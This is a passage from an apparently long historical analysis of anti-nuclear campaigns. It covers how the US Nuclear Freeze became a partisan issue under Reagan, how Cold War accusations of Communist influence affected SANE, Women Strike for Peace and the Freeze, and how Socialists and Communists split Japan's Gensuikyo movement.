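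The same poll found that 43 per cent of the general public approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms. If 72 per cent supported the Freeze, at least 15 per cent of the public must have held both opinions (43 + 72 − 100), which is about a third of those who approved of Reagan's policy. This minimum is rough because the two figures come from different surveys. The true share was probably higher, because the calculation assumes that everyone who did not approve of Reagan's policy supported the Freeze. Overall support for the Freeze also did not change from 1982 to 1983. If Republicans had abandoned it in large numbers after Reagan attacked it, overall support should have fallen, unless gains among Democrats and independents offset the loss.

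Support was much weaker if people thought the Soviet Union would benefit. In June 1982 a New York Times/CBS poll found 72 per cent in favour of freezing both arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 per cent if this would give the Soviets an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). More than half of the Freeze's supporters therefore backed it only on the condition that the Soviets gained no advantage. Forsberg's proposal met that condition on paper, but only if people accepted that the two sides were equal. Most British voters took a similar view of their own bomb, which they wanted to keep as long as Russia had one.

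Experts disagreed about which country was ahead. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) explained that the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers and missiles that could carry heavier loads. Soviet forces were also newer, so American weapons would age sooner under a freeze. Reagan argued that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would make their lead permanent. The day after the November referendums, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) accepted that the idea was popular but argued that Americans had long opposed agreements that left their country weaker.

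Verification was a second weak point. Governments could watch missile deployments and full flight tests from a distance, but they could not easily monitor what factories produced. Earlier treaties had mostly limited launchers because launchers are easier to count than weapons. Pollsters who asked about a "verifiable" freeze were asking people to assume this problem had been solved. A Republican who said yes could later oppose a particular resolution in Congress without changing their mind, if they believed the Soviets would cheat.

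### Two resolutions, each with sponsors from both parties

Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze in March 1982. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who was hawkish on defence, and John Warner, a Republican, offered a rival version, in which the freeze would come only after both countries had cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. Reagan endorsed their version. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that the argument had shifted from whether to freeze to which should come first, the freeze or the reductions.

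The order mattered because an immediate freeze would have stopped Reagan's new bombers and submarines and the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. The Jackson–Warner plan would have let the United States keep building all of them during negotiations. Each resolution had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, so the sponsors' names gave voters little help in telling which side was their party's. Reagan gave them a much clearer party cue by opposing the freeze and supporting Jackson–Warner.

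In the files of Reagan's presidential library, Maar found a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, advised the administration to adopt the language of the freeze if it wanted to win over part of the movement. Another aide, Red Cavaney, recommended against deriding the freeze's supporters. Republicans could therefore tell voters that they too wanted a freeze, on better terms. Reagan also attacked the campaign more harshly, including by claiming that the Soviets were manipulating it.

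In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution for an immediate freeze. Seven Republicans voted for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In the full House on 5 August, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, proposed replacing its text with one that put reductions first. The House accepted his substitute by 204 votes to 202. In a diary entry published by the Reagan Foundation (1982), Reagan credited his own phone calls for the result.

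Republicans backed Broomfield by 151 to 27, and Democrats opposed him by 175 to 53. This means 15 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats voted for the immediate freeze, a gap of 62 points. Politicians had therefore divided sharply within five months of the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, while towns that had voted for Reagan were also voting for the Freeze. But Reagan won only with the help of Democrats, many of them southern conservatives. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1982), he thanked Broomfield and one of the Democrats, Samuel Stratton.

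### What the House passed in 1983

Democrats gained 26 House seats in the November 1982 elections, largely because of a deep recession, and the Freeze's supporters tried again. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new version by 27 votes to 9, with the support of four Republicans and all but one Democrat. That was three fewer Republicans than the year before, though the committee's membership had changed.

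The full House debated the Freeze for more than 40 hours over seven weeks. Opponents offered many amendments, some of which nearly passed. One that would have let Reagan choose between negotiating the freeze and his own plan for reductions failed by only 215 votes to 209, according to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. When the Democratic leaders moved to limit further amendments, 214 Democrats and no Republicans voted for the motion, while 160 Republicans and 34 Democrats voted against it. The Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, insisted that the Freeze was not a party issue. Its opponents replied that Democrats were turning it into a vote of no confidence in Reagan.

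On 4 May 1983 the House passed the resolution by 278 votes to 149. Democrats supported it by 218 to 43, while Republicans opposed it by 106 to 60. This meant that 84 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans voted in favour, a gap of 47 points, which was narrower than in 1982. The referendum victories may have persuaded some Republicans, but the text had also become much easier for them to accept.

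The campaign had asked for an immediate halt. The House told negotiators to pursue one but also to decide "when and how" to achieve it. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), an entry in a database of congressional votes, summarises the other changes. The freeze would exclude submarines, and each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The United States could keep modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution would not interfere with NATO's 1979 decision to send new missiles to Europe. Under an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, any freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan praised that amendment in particular.

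Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reports that both sides claimed victory. Illinois Issues (1983), a magazine on state politics, judged that the amended text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor fully repudiated it. The House had weakened the Freeze, but this did not make it much less partisan. In the Illinois delegation, every Democrat but one voted for it and every Republican voted against it.

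The Freeze also had a limited effect on weapons. In December 1982 Congress had held up money for building the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, call this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. But on 24 May 1983, less than three weeks after the Freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of a presidential commission that wanted to deploy the missile. Reagan thanked members of both parties. Since 218 Democrats had voted for a freeze and the party controlled the House, some Democrats must have thought they could support both the Freeze and the MX.

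On 31 October 1983 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's freeze amendment, which killed it. Republicans held 55 seats, so at least three Democrats must have voted to table it. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reports that the Senate also signalled support for "build-down", an alternative favoured by Reagan, under which each side would retire more warheads than it added. Kennedy tried again a month before the 1984 election and lost 55 to 42.

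### Reagan offers another answer to the same fear

Reagan announced his plan for missile defence on 23 March 1983, in the middle of the House debate on the Freeze. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for a shield that would stop Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan offered the prospect of making the missiles useless, whereas the Freeze would have left Americans relying on the threat of retaliation, at least until reductions came. Republican voters who feared nuclear war now had a proposal from their own president that seemed to go further than the Democrats'.

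Some of the plan's supporters had seen this advantage beforehand. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that defensive technology would be an effective reply to freeze advocates. A writer at the Heritage Foundation predicted that it would turn the movement "inside out". This does not prove that Reagan chose missile defence to defeat the Freeze, since he also disliked nuclear weapons and had his own reasons to want a shield. Public support was also inconsistent, with national polls ranging from majorities against missile defence to about 75 per cent in favour, depending heavily on the question.

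Events also made the Freeze harder to promote. In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, which made it harder to argue for an agreement with Moscow. In November nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. White House spokesmen did not dispute how terrible such a war would be, but presented deterrence and Reagan's arms reduction proposals as the way to prevent one. In a master's thesis on nuclear fear in the 1980s, Powell finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining when the film appeared.

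Reagan's language softened as the election approached. He had been saying since April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in January 1984 he gave a speech imagining two Soviet citizens, Ivan and Anya, getting on well with an American couple. The change in tone gave people who had supported the Freeze because Reagan seemed reckless less reason to worry about him, but it did not stop the weapons programmes that other supporters wanted to end.

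### The Freeze in the 1984 election

By then all the major candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination supported the Freeze. Senator Alan Cranston of California made it the centre of his campaign, but he won only about 2 per cent of the vote in the New Hampshire primary and withdrew. Democrats who cared about the issue could choose stronger candidates who also supported the Freeze. Many activists preferred Jesse Jackson, while others supported Walter Mondale, the former vice-president who won the nomination. The party added the Freeze to its platform that summer, and the Freeze campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan.

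The Freeze was now clearly a party issue, with Mondale in favour and Reagan against. Reagan won 49 states and 58.8 per cent of the vote, to Mondale's 40.6. But Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, later told Wittner that Reagan's aides had regarded the Freeze as a serious threat to his re-election.

The Freeze is very unlikely to have cost Mondale the 1984 election. Reagan won by 18.2 points, so Mondale would have needed just over 9 per cent of all voters to switch to him from Reagan. If voters felt as the public had in 1983, when 72 per cent supported the Freeze and 20 per cent opposed it, almost half of the opponents would have to have been people who would otherwise have voted for Mondale. Most opponents were presumably Reagan supporters already.

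A great many of the Freeze's supporters, perhaps most, clearly did not vote on it. Even if everyone who voted for Mondale favoured the Freeze, another 31 per cent of voters favoured it and did not choose him (72 − 40.6), which is more than two-fifths of its supporters. The economy was growing fast, and unemployment had fallen from nearly 11 per cent at the end of 1982 to a little over 7 per cent. Mondale had also promised to raise taxes and, according to Maar, failed to make arms control a defining issue. The Freeze probably changed few votes in either direction.

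The Freeze was popular, unlike the policy that had lost British Labour votes in 1983, but it mattered too little to voters to help Mondale. A Republican who agreed with the Freeze could vote for Reagan without giving up much, particularly when Reagan was also promising to reduce the danger.

### Whether joining the Democrats was a mistake

Historians and former activists still disagree about this. Maar thinks the Freeze's success hurt it. Politicians found they could win votes by endorsing the idea and then weaken it or vote for new missiles. Meanwhile, the movement tied itself to a Democratic Party that was only lukewarm about the idea. Some critics on the left had warned at the time that the campaign could easily become an ordinary arms-control effort.

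Pam Solo, one of the campaign's strategists, made a similar criticism in *From Protest to Policy* (1988), arguing that the Freeze moved to Congress before it had built enough strength outside and then lost control of its own proposal. The Californian campaign shows how the movement could fail to build that strength. Harold Willens, a wealthy businessman who financed much of the campaign, made decisions in Los Angeles and expected activists elsewhere to follow. One activist complained that the money spent on advertising had done nothing to build networks that could produce 100 letters to a politician at short notice. But this was a statewide referendum campaign run by the movement's own supporters, so dependence on Democratic politicians cannot have caused all of the movement's organisational problems.

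The sociologist David Meyer puts less weight on the movement's choices. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), he explains that Reagan's early policies shut out moderate politicians and arms-control experts, who then brought money, expertise and respectability to the protest. Once the administration made concessions and these allies regained influence, they were content with much less than a freeze. On this view, the campaign would have shrunk after 1983 even if it had kept its distance from the Democrats.

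Wittner considers the Freeze much more successful than it looked in 1984. He argues that public pressure pushed Reagan to change his rhetoric and then to seek agreements with the Soviet Union, which led to a missile treaty in 1987. If he is right, the movement could influence a president from the other party without winning the election. Others, including J. Michael Hogan, a scholar of political rhetoric, doubt that it had much influence. Meyer's and Wittner's accounts can be reconciled, since the same concessions could have been both a result of the protest and a reason for its decline.

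The vote counts in Congress support part of each side's case. The freeze resolution would not have passed the House without the Democrats, whose leaders gave it weeks of debate. But Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it if the Senate had agreed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Overriding a veto would have taken 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted, so even with all 45 Democrats, supporters would have needed 22 of the 55 Republicans. The Freeze's victories in Republican towns were among its best arguments for winning over those senators, and the movement probably weakened those arguments by spending 1984 trying to defeat a Republican president.

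## What accusations of Communist influence did to American campaigners

The Freeze became a Democratic cause partly because its leaders took it into elections. Opponents can also give a movement a political label its members never chose. They often start from a fact, such as an unpopular foreign government wanting the same thing or a few organisers belonging to an unpopular party. People who cannot judge whether a proposal is safe can then judge it by who else supports it. The movement must either expel the suspected members, which can look like an admission that the accusation is true, or keep them, which invites more accusations.

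During the Cold War, opponents of American peace campaigns accused the campaigns of being Communist. Republicans and Democrats both rejected Communism, so the accusation could reduce a campaign's support in both parties. Two of the senators who did the most to spread it around 1960 were Democrats, Thomas Dodd of Connecticut and James Eastland of Mississippi.

### The rally at Madison Square Garden

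The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in November 1957 under Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review. A reference article from EBSCO attributes its fast growth to fear that radioactivity from nuclear tests caused cancer. In 1958 SANE urged Americans to write to President Dwight Eisenhower asking him to halt that summer's tests in the Pacific. According to Time's *The Atom*, the New York Daily News said it did not wish to accuse the people who had signed the appeal, but said their aims matched those of the Communists.

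SANE planned its first very large meeting for 19 May 1960, at Madison Square Garden in New York. SANE's printed programme lists Alfred Landon, the Republican presidential candidate of 1936, alongside the Democratic governor of Michigan, the union leader Walter Reuther and the singer Harry Belafonte. SANE was clearly trying to present a test ban as a cause for both parties.

Dodd was investigating whether Communists had organised the rally. Six days before the rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams of SANE's Greater New York committee in a hearing published as *Communist infiltration in nuclear test ban movement* (1960). Abrams refused to answer questions about Communist membership, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Cousins dismissed him.

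*Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960), a report for a left-wing weekly, says that nearly 20,000 people came to the rally. They booed Eisenhower, and afterwards the socialist Norman Thomas led 5,000 of them in prayer outside the United Nations. Dodd made his charge public only after the rally, and then called on SANE to remove any Communists. The turnout therefore does not show that the public ignored his charge.

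SANE's board soon adopted a rule that, as Cousins described it, barred Communists and also anyone who was not free to criticise other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. In November 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back Sane Against Eastland*, the national committee ended the charters of its New York groups and replaced them with new neighbourhood committees. Robert Gilmore, a pacifist on the national board, resigned in protest, and other members and some local chapters left too. The number of members SANE lost is uncertain.

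SANE had a reasonable case for the rule. It wanted both governments to stop testing, and members who excused Soviet tests would have made it harder to persuade Americans that a ban was fair. But the rule did not satisfy SANE's accusers. Eastland's subcommittee brought up the New York groups again in 1961, after SANE had dissolved them. H. Stuart Hughes, a Harvard historian who sponsored SANE, thought the subcommittee's real aim was to discredit the whole peace movement.

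The subcommittee was also pursuing the chemist Linus Pauling, who risked a charge of contempt of Congress in 1960 for refusing to name people who had helped collect signatures against nuclear tests. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) warned that the public identified the disarmament movement with Pauling, so an attack on him would affect everyone in it. According to Time's *Science*, Dodd said of Pauling, "He believes he is working for peace. I know I am." Dodd supported arms control and may have sincerely believed that Communists were harming it, but the subcommittee's investigations could still give opponents of arms control a reason to dismiss anyone who campaigned for it.

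### Women Strike for Peace refuses to screen its members

On 1 November 1961 about 50,000 women in 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against nuclear weapons. The organiser, Women Strike for Peace, had no formal membership or elected leaders and did not ask participants about their politics, according to Infinite Women, a website of biographies. Dagmar Wilson, an illustrator who had started the protest, thought Communism was out of date but would not exclude people for believing in it. The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson* contrasts this with SANE and several larger organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, that had adopted rules against Communists.

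The House Un-American Activities Committee, which had been investigating alleged Communists since the 1930s, summoned 14 women in December 1962. It published the hearings as *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1962), a title that shows what it expected to find. The group decided to embarrass the committee. Supporters filled the room, some with babies, and they applauded the witnesses and handed them flowers. When the committee asked Wilson whether she would let Communists take leading roles, she replied that she could not control who joined and did not want to. Many newspapers found the congressmen ridiculous.

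Refusing to screen members had risks too. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *HUAC Opposition* (1965) includes a January 1965 photograph of Wilson and her colleague Donna Allen, who were facing charges of contempt of Congress for refusing to testify in a closed hearing. An appeals court later overturned their convictions.

The two cases suggest that a movement can survive such accusations without expelling anyone, but they don't provide a fair comparison of the two responses. SANE had chapters, charters and a national board, so Dodd could demand expulsions and SANE could carry them out. Women Strike for Peace had no membership to revoke. Its supporters also presented themselves as housewives and mothers, which made it hard for the committee to portray them as a threat, and by late 1962 Congress's anti-Communist investigators had lost some of their power to frighten people. President Kennedy's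 science adviser reportedly gave the group major credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. Even if that overstates its role, the hearings evidently had not ruined its reputation in the White House.

### Reagan's charge against the Freeze

In October 1982, a month before the Freeze referendums, President Reagan told an audience in Ohio that the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America", who were manipulating honest people. When reporters asked whom he meant, he said he had no Americans in mind. That autumn a senator accused the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, of involvement in peace groups. His speech, preserved by the Reagan Library, included documents from Peace Links, a women's organisation. At a press conference on 11 November, Reagan said there was "no question about foreign agents" whom the Soviets had sent to help create and sustain the movement.

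Reporters asked for the evidence, and the press secretary answered the next day with a list of State Department documents, a congressional report and magazine articles, two of them from Reader's Digest. The answer is in a White House file, published as Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982). According to a television report in the same file, none of the government documents mentioned Soviet involvement in the American Freeze. Mark Hatfield, the Republican co-sponsor of the Freeze resolution, demanded the agents' names. He said he had fought Communists in China while in the navy and had not found one in the Freeze movement.

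Barron made the most specific accusations in *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, one of the Reader's Digest articles. Barron wrote that the KGB had helped to organise the Freeze campaign, citing as evidence that two Soviet visitors, one of them a KGB officer, took part in its founding conference in March 1981. The conference also came a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a freeze.

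Randall Forsberg, who wrote the original Freeze proposal, answered each point in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* in The Christian Science Monitor. The proposal appeared in April 1980, ten months before Brezhnev's speech, and activists began planning the conference in September 1980. They invited the two visitors to explain publicly how Moscow might react to a freeze. The visitors were unenthusiastic and urged Americans to ratify an existing arms treaty instead. Brezhnev's speech also concerned only medium-range missiles in Europe, whereas the Freeze covered all nuclear weapons.

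American government analysts who monitored Soviet broadcasts and newspapers reached conclusions closer to Forsberg's. In a memorandum of 23 November 1982, also in the White House file, they wrote that Moscow welcomed the movement but did not endorse its specific proposals. Soviet commentators had seemed surprised by the movement's strength that spring, which would be odd if their government had created it. But the analysts studied only public statements and could not rule out secret Soviet help.

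### What the official inquiries found

The FBI did have evidence of secret activity. Edward O'Malley, its head of counterintelligence, told the House intelligence committee in July 1982 that the KGB passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members held the main posts in the US Peace Council, which belonged to a Soviet-controlled international organisation. The council had helped plan the disarmament march in New York that June. KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings and help plan demonstrations. But O'Malley did not attribute the march's turnout of about 500,000 to any of these groups.

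People on each side claimed that this testimony showed they had been right. The committee's Democratic chairman, Edward Boland, said it provided no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the Freeze. White House aides thought it supported the president. In a January 1983 note in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), one aide called Reagan's claim a "careful and limited statement that there is influence", but recommended that he say no more about it. The testimony did support the claim that the Soviets were trying to influence the movement. But Reagan had also said that foreign agents helped to create it, and O'Malley had given no evidence of that.

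In March 1983 the FBI answered the question more directly in a 29-page report prepared at Boland's request. It did not believe that the Soviets had achieved a dominant role in the Freeze or that they "directly control or manipulate the movement", according to an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily (1983). It did find that Soviet efforts to exploit peace campaigns had increased over the previous two years, and that the KGB was seeking contacts with religious figures and collecting biographical details about activists it might recruit. The Republican congressman who released the report said he wanted Americans to understand Soviet tactics, so even though the report largely cleared the movement, it gave opponents another chance to discuss the movement alongside the KGB.

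### Why some people believed it

The Soviet efforts were real, and the evidence for them was stronger in Europe than in America. Time's *The KGB* describes several cases. Danish intelligence watched a peace activist meet KGB agents who promised to help pay for newspaper advertisements supporting a nuclear-free Scandinavia. In November 1981 Norway expelled a suspected agent who had offered people bribes to write letters to newspapers against NATO's new missiles. In West Germany an official inquiry found circumstantial evidence of KGB involvement in the 1981 demonstrations, but no proof. Anyone who had read about such cases would have found it plausible that the KGB was doing the same in the United States.

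Reagan's claim was also difficult to disprove. He refused to give details because they came from intelligence, so listeners had to decide whether to trust him. He repeatedly said that most supporters of the Freeze were sincere, which let people believe the charge without thinking badly of neighbours who had signed a petition.

Other critics cared more about what the movement failed to criticise. In an editorial of December 1982, preserved in the White House files, the Wall Street Journal conceded that most people in the movement were sincere and that it would have existed without any Communists, but complained that the New York marchers had directed their anger at Washington and carried hardly any signs about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. The newspaper wanted the movement to purge its Communists, as American trade unions had done. SANE had tried much the same remedy in 1960, but it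 failed to stop the accusations.

The editorial had a point about the effect on outsiders. If speakers at a rally criticise only one of two governments building weapons, people who distrust the other will wonder whose side the organisers are on. But the Freeze asked both governments to stop, and marchers who wanted to change American policy had good reason to address the government they could vote out.

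### Lost support and damage inside the movement

There is little evidence that the charge of Communist influence lost the Freeze much public support. No survey seems to have tested its effect directly, so the evidence is indirect. Nearly 11 million people voted for Freeze measures a month after Reagan first made the charge, Congress still delayed the MX missile that December, and national support for the Freeze did not fall in 1983.

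These results make a collapse in support very unlikely, but they would not reveal a smaller loss among Republicans. If Republicans made up 30 per cent of the public and one in ten of them abandoned the Freeze because of the charge, national support would have fallen by 3 points. The polls could easily have missed a change of that size, though it might have mattered in a contest as close as California's. The charge also came from a Republican president who opposed the Freeze anyway, so Republicans who turned against the Freeze may have been following their party rather than responding to the charge.

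The public's reaction in 1960 is even harder to judge. SANE was still holding rallies that October, including one in Boston where someone threw an egg (The Harvard Crimson, *In Boston*, 1960). In April 1961 the sociologist Nathan Glazer asked in *The Peace Movement in America… 1961* why the American peace movement had never attracted the mass support that Britain's had. This weakness was long-standing, so Dodd cannot have caused all of it. The 1963 test ban treaty then calmed public fears about fallout, which would have reduced interest in SANE whatever Dodd had done.

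The damage inside SANE is much better documented. Its leaders dissolved their own New York groups less than six months after filling Madison Square Garden. They also had to deal with the investigation itself, and Penn Libraries' guide to SANE's records lists a folder of legal papers on Dodd's subcommittee. EBSCO's article blames Cousins's "confused response" for undermining SANE's early success. On that view, much of the harm came from its leaders' reaction to the charge, and they might have avoided some of it by defending their members or agreeing on a membership rule before anyone in Congress demanded one.

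Freeze leaders disputed the evidence, with help from senators of both parties and from the ACLU. The Michigan Daily reported that one newspaper withdrew an editorial that had given the accusations qualified support, and that its editors apologised, after the ACLU protested about guilt by association. SANE recovered and later merged with the Freeze campaign. Scott (2024), in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*, calls the merged group the largest peace organisation in the United States.

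## How Socialists and Communists split the Japanese movement

American campaigners spent years denying that Communists ran their movement. In Japan, where the Communist Party was legal, its members openly helped run the national campaign against nuclear weapons, alongside Socialists, trade unionists and, at first, conservatives. Socialists and Communists both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they split the campaign in two less than ten years after its first petition.

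### The Suginami petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Fallout covered the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. The boat's radio operator died that September. Inspectors found radioactivity in tuna from 856 boats, and 485.7 tonnes of fish went to waste. Customers stopped buying fish, so people who had never taken part in politics had a practical reason to object to the tests.

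The best-known petition began in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo. Suginami City's *原水爆禁止署名運動*, a local history, describes how Tomiko Sugawara, who ran a fish shop with her husband, asked the audience after a women's lecture on 16 April to help collect signatures. The next day the ward council voted unanimously for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. In May, 27 local organisations launched a petition, which they described as a movement of the whole nation and not of any party. By July they had 273,916 signatures, about 70 per cent of the ward's population. Women had collected about 170,000 of the first 260,000.

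By September 1955 the national total was 32,590,907 signatures, in a country of about 89 million people. More than half came from campaigns in the prefectures, where local assemblies and the national federations of women's and youth groups did much of the work, according to *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang, 2023). An official of the Suginami campaign thought the Communists and the conservative Liberals had been the most helpful parties. The conservative prime minister, Ichiro Hatoyama, sent his congratulations when the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs opened in Hiroshima in August 1955.

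The organisers founded a permanent national council, Gensuikyo, that September to ban nuclear weapons and help the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Local politicians tried to protect its all-party reputation. In 1956 the chairmen of city councils drafted a declaration that credited labour unions and the pro-Soviet World Peace Council with driving the movement. They then rewrote it to emphasise local councils instead, because they did not want people to think that only the left was in charge.

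### The conservatives leave

Opponents were already calling the movement "red" by the end of 1955, as Naono (2023) notes in *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions*. But conservatives did not leave in large numbers until the dispute over the government's plan to revise the US–Japan Security Treaty, which allowed American forces to stay in Japan. The left opposed the revision. Some campaigners feared that the treaty would lead to a nuclear-armed Japan, so they thought opponents of the bomb should oppose the treaty too. In March 1959 Gensuikyo joined the leadership of the national campaign against the revision.

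This was difficult for conservatives who opposed the bomb but supported the American alliance. In July 1959 the Hiroshima prefectural assembly, where the governing Liberal Democratic Party had a large majority, refused to subsidise that summer's world conference. The party's national leaders backed the decision, and the cabinet agreed that local authorities should stop funding Gensuikyo. The party also accused Gensuikyo of running a "fake peace movement" and talked about setting up a rival.

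About 20,000 people still came to the conference, more than ever before, so losing the conservatives did not make the movement look weaker at first. The strain was clearer in the women's federation. Its Hiroshima branch had more than 400,000 members, some of whom were also on the board of the Liberal Democrats' women's section, and the branch agreed to attend only if it could stay strictly neutral. Iku Nakamura of the federation asked the conference to leave the treaty out, since most women did not yet know much about it. Masaharu Hatanaka, a Gensuikyo director, argued that the movement would be meaningless if it avoided political issues. He had a point, because Japan's security depended on a country with nuclear weapons, but the treaty divided Gensuikyo's supporters in a way that opposing the bomb did not.

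In November 1961 the Democratic Socialists, an anti-Communist party that had broken away from the Socialists, joined allied unions to found a separate council called Kakkin. It promised to oppose nuclear weapons in any country and to keep politics out of the movement. The second promise was hard to believe because a party backed the council. By the end of 1963 Kakkin had given 4.67 million yen to a new survivors' group led by a Liberal Democratic councillor in Hiroshima.

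### Nuclear tests by "any country"

Socialists and Communists were now the main groups left in Gensuikyo, although the women's and youth federations were still members. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958. In August 1961, Gensuikyo's world conference resolved to condemn any government that resumed testing as an "enemy of peace and humanity". Naono thinks the delegates probably had the United States in mind. About two weeks after the conference, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Gensuikyo declared "strong opposition", but also suggested that international tensions had left the Soviets little choice.

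The Communist Party supported the Soviet tests as a defence against American nuclear weapons. It thought it was "wrongheaded" to put socialist and imperialist tests in the same category, in the words of a slogan quoted by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. The Socialist Party and Sohyo, the large union federation that supported it, opposed tests by any country. At the 1962 world conference they proposed a protest against the Soviet tests and walked out when the conference refused.

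On 21 February 1963 the Socialists and their allies, who had a majority in Gensuikyo's leadership, made opposition to tests by any country one of its principles and resolved that nobody who disagreed could take part. In *My Life* (Nishimoto, 2013), Makoto Kitanishi, a political scientist who helped to run the Hiroshima branch, said he objected to this "exclusion theory" because a people's movement should have room for different ideas. The Communist Party rejected the new principle, and the following week all of Gensuikyo's directors resigned. They also had to cancel a rally planned for the anniversary of the Bikini test. SANE had adopted a rule against Communists in 1960, but Gensuikyo's Communists had enough supporters to fight back.

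### The Hiroshima conference of 1963

The Hiroshima branch took charge of that year's world conference, hoping to keep everyone together. On 5 August, the opening day, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Ichiro Moritaki, a leader of the Hiroshima branch who also chaired the national survivors' organisation, welcomed the treaty as a first step towards a total ban. Some Sohyo representatives wanted to make support for the treaty another principle of the movement.

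The Communist Party newspaper, Akahata, set out the party's objections to the treaty in *On Interventions in and Subversive Activities Against the Democratic Movements* (1965). The party argued that the treaty fell short of the total ban the movement had always demanded, and that it would stop socialist countries other than the Soviet Union from strengthening their defences. This restriction mattered most to China, which was then about a year from its first nuclear test. The Communists also thought the treaty made the American government look peaceful while it was widening the war in Vietnam.

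The Communist Party had defended Soviet tests in 1961, but it now sided with China and opposed a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so it was not simply following orders from Moscow. Akahata complained that Soviet officials had secretly encouraged the party's opponents at the 1963 conference. The Japanese and Soviet parties broke with each other in 1964 over two Japanese Communist members of parliament who had voted for the treaty, according to *The Japanese Communist Party's View of Gorbachev's Perestroika* (Berton, 1989).

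Moritaki's opening speech was a compromise. The organisers changed "nuclear tests by any nation" to "any kind of nuclear test of any nation", but kept a passage praising the treaty. When Moritaki began to speak that evening, crowds got up and left. Kitanishi told Nishimoto that Sohyo's leaders had decided on a boycott without telling the Hiroshima organisers. The unions therefore walked out on a speech that largely matched their position. Kitanishi thought they were afraid of losing later votes, because the Communists could bring more people to the conference. The Communists and their allies took control and passed a strongly anti-American resolution.

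In March 1964 the branches in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Shizuoka (the Lucky Dragon's home prefecture) set up their own liaison group. The women's and youth federations left Gensuikyo in April, and Gensuikyo expelled Moritaki from its leadership in June. On 1 February 1965 the Socialist side founded a rival national body, Gensuikin, which Akahata dismissed as a "splinter organization".

### Why a shared goal did not prevent the split

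The Socialists and Communists competed for many of the same voters, union members and activists. Around 1959 the Communists had only one seat in each house of parliament, but they had great influence in Gensuikyo, whose conferences attracted thousands of people and delegations from abroad. The Socialists, the much larger party, had long been reluctant to join a united front with the Communists. Each party therefore had a reason to keep the other from running the movement, and because both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, both had more reason to want control of it.

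Gensuikyo's organisation made the conflict worse. It held a single world conference each year and issued declarations for the whole movement, so the parties had to settle their differences in public or leave one side defeated. The dispute over Soviet tests was especially suited to this kind of struggle because it separated Socialists from Communists, though Kitanishi recalled that outsiders found it hard to understand.

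The dispute was partly a pretext, but people who had joined because they feared fallout could reasonably ask why a peace movement should excuse fallout from Soviet bombs. Koike and Wang mostly blame the Communists, who they say put opposition to America ahead of the humanitarian appeal that had won the movement wide support. Their argument is persuasive for 1961, when Communists were unwilling to apply the movement's own resolution to the Soviet Union. By 1963 the Socialists and Sohyo shared the blame, since they had tried to exclude people who disagreed and then abandoned a conference despite attempts there to accommodate them.

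### How the survivors stayed together

The same dispute nearly broke up Hidankyo, the national confederation of survivors' groups. Hidankyo was founded in 1956 and had member organisations in 39 of Japan's 47 prefectures by 1961, but it depended on Gensuikyo for money. In the 1957 financial year it received 1.09 million yen from Gensuikyo and only 2,600 yen in membership fees.

Some local groups wanted to leave Gensuikyo because they thought it cared more about the security treaty than about survivors. The group in Oita left Hidankyo itself in 1962 and joined Kakkin. Others stayed loyal to Gensuikyo, including those in Iwate and Fukuoka, which its local branches had helped set up. Party membership therefore only partly explains which side people took.

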